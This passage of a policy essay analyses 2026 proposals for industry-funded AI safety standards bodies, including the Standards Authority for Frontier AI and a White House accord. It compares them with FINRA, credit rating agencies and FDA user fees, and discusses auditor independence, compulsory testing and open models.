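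The plan then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

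As with SB 1047, the industry was divided, and the companies that wanted less oversight got more of what they asked for. This outcome is consistent with corporate influence, but officials who already disliked regulation may have needed little persuading.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

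Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027 and tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They still use FINRA as their model but have dropped federal supervision, one of the two things that make FINRA more than a trade association.

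According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the resources to keep up. Stan reports that nobody has set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

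The working group discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes would bring independence of mind, but METR refuses money from developers, and she would be advising a body that developers had set up.

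One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the effort. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The signatories included both companies whose leaders had opposed a standards body. The accord left each company in charge of its own oversight, which probably made it easier to accept. Basu summed up its terms as "police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed at the event that the administration preferred working with AI companies to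 regulating them.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers in the accord: safety controls, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits, and oversight by a board committee. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government task force began work in October and told developers to report incidents. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

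The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

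Each company therefore has to hire its auditor at least a month before its standards are due, and might be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls should not judge them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also complains that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and a customer might mistake a favourable report on a narrow subject for approval of the whole system.

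Desai's complaint is correct, although she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about qualifications, which would favour established firms like hers. OpenAI already says that its agreements with outside assessors fulfil the accord, although the one with Transluce lasts six weeks. Accounting had the same problem until 2002, when Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies after the collapse of the energy company Enron, but the accord has nothing comparable.

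### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who sits on the board | Who can block a release | Who supervises the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for comparison | Member firms | Public governors outnumber industry | It does not approve each product, but can suspend or expel firms | The SEC |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Mostly industry | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives; shares not stated | Nobody at first; later a model must pass its tests to enter the US market | Federal government; agency not named |
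| White House plan reported in July | Industry, if it follows FINRA | Not published | Not published | The SEC |
| Amodei's proposal | Not stated | Not stated; a public agency or private organisations would test | The government | The government, for private testers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced; presumably its members | Undecided | No such power announced | No government body |
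| White House accord | Each company, for its own auditor | An independent committee of each company's own board | Only the company | A government task force follows progress but has no stated power to enforce the promises |

The Authority could satisfy someone who wants governments to defer to the developers' expertise. Hassabis's plan suits people who want to rely on that expertise while outsiders develop their own, provided its second stage happens. Amodei's plan would give the companies the least discretion over release and comes closest to separating knowledge of a risk from the right to accept it, although he still proposes which four risks count.

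### The record of regulators paid by industry

FINRA's critics think it has been too gentle with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA labelled nobody in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms that handle investment disputes, but Bennett's criticism came from someone who had run the enforcement.

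These complaints are about a regulator that has a public majority on its board and a federal agency overseeing it. The Authority has promised neither, so the complaints are a bigger problem for it than for a version that the SEC would supervise.

Credit rating agencies are a worse precedent. A bank that wanted to sell bonds paid an agency to rate them, and could go to another agency if it expected a low grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this arrangement the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators.

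The comparison with rating agencies fits some of the AI plans better than others. A single body with compulsory fees would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient assessor, though its members could still collectively press it to be lenient. The accord's auditors are much closer to the rating agencies, because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

A public majority does not fully solve this problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article, two of whose three writers had been senior AI officials in government, warns of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest. It suggests instead that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

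That design is better than a single fund of industry money, because a company that paid for the machines would gain little influence over the standard. But neutral funding is scarce. Congress has given the existing testing centre very little money, and several of the largest private donors to AI safety have had financial ties to the developers.

### Getting from voluntary to required

Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary standards, but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent audits to check whether companies had met the standards.

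Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only if they work, but he gives no date and does not say who would judge whether they do. If the companies had a say in that judgement, they could call the science immature, as they have before, and the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. A statute could prevent this by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless an independent panel found them inadequate.

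The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would also overlap with an existing arrangement. An executive order in June had already invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, without any power to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The plan's main additions are better-funded testers and the second stage.

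A private body cannot reach the second stage by itself. The Authority could expel a company that released a model against its advice, but only a government can forbid the sale. Rivals who agree to delay their products also risk breaking American competition law, so a slowdown arranged by a purely private body could be challenged in court. Federal supervision might protect the companies from that risk.

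There is also a good argument against hurrying to make tests compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations paper observes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. A flawed compulsory test could keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. These problems are a better reason to revise the tests often, as Hassabis proposes, than to leave them voluntary.

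### Open models

Developers of open models fear that rivals with closed models will write rules that open models cannot meet. According to 李, the working group does not expect the Authority's first assessments to cover Meta or many open-model developers. Its standards could apply to them later, if their models became capable enough. By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have written those standards and the definition of a frontier model.

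The same rules can also affect open and closed developers differently. Hassabis expects companies to repair serious faults after release. A company that runs its own model can do that quickly, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. Testers would therefore have reason to demand a wider margin of safety from open models before release, which may be justified but is also what closed competitors would want.

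Hassabis partly addresses this fear by giving open-source representatives board seats and exempting models below the frontier, but the exemption doesn't help a challenger that is catching up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best American models. If a foreign developer published the weights of such a model, an American ban could stop companies from offering it as a service but could hardly stop people from downloading it. The rule would then mostly burden American open-model developers.

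### Speed, money and talent

Sacks defends industry-funded bodies on the grounds of speed. In August he argued that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He said companies would have to wait for their models to be approved, and the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026). An industry-funded body could hire quickly and rewrite its tests every few months without going through federal rule-making.

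Some of this advantage would disappear once the tests became compulsory, because a private body with too few testers would also keep companies waiting. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the slowness of government. Because Congress can take years to act, he wants legislators to begin now, before the models become more dangerous.

The argument about money is stronger. Developers could easily pay for a larger testing body than the British or American government does, but they could do so without helping to run it. Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees to review their products since 1992, and the agency still decides which drugs to approve. Its critics say the fees make it too eager to please the companies, so a levy on AI developers would not entirely remove the problem of industry influence. It would at least leave the decision with officials whom Congress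 can question.

The defenders' best argument is about recruiting talent. A private body could offer salaries that the civil service can't, and hire people whom an administration might reject because they had once worked for Anthropic. It would probably find good testers sooner than a new agency could. Those testers would need the same cooling-off periods and disclosure rules as other evaluators.

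### Access, secrets and public trust

Even good testers would need access to the models. The Council on Foreign Relations paper criticizes the current arrangement, in which companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal would leave that discretion in place. The Authority could make access a condition of membership, but a company with an alarming model could resign.

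A body that saw every leading developer's unreleased models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings, such as a new way to break into power stations, would be national security secrets. FINRA has never faced these problems. If intelligence agencies took control of the findings, the public would learn little about them, but if the government stayed out, a foreign power might discover a dangerous ability first.

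The same authors doubt that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They also expect the American public to distrust a body that examines the risks that worry companies and security agencies but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

Hassabis, Amodei and the companies behind the Authority might answer that a testing body should do one job well and leave those subjects to other regulators. That is reasonable if such regulators exist and have enough staff. A model that passed every test in Hassabis's plan could then be used to decide benefit claims, and the Standards Body would have no duty to check whose claims were refused.
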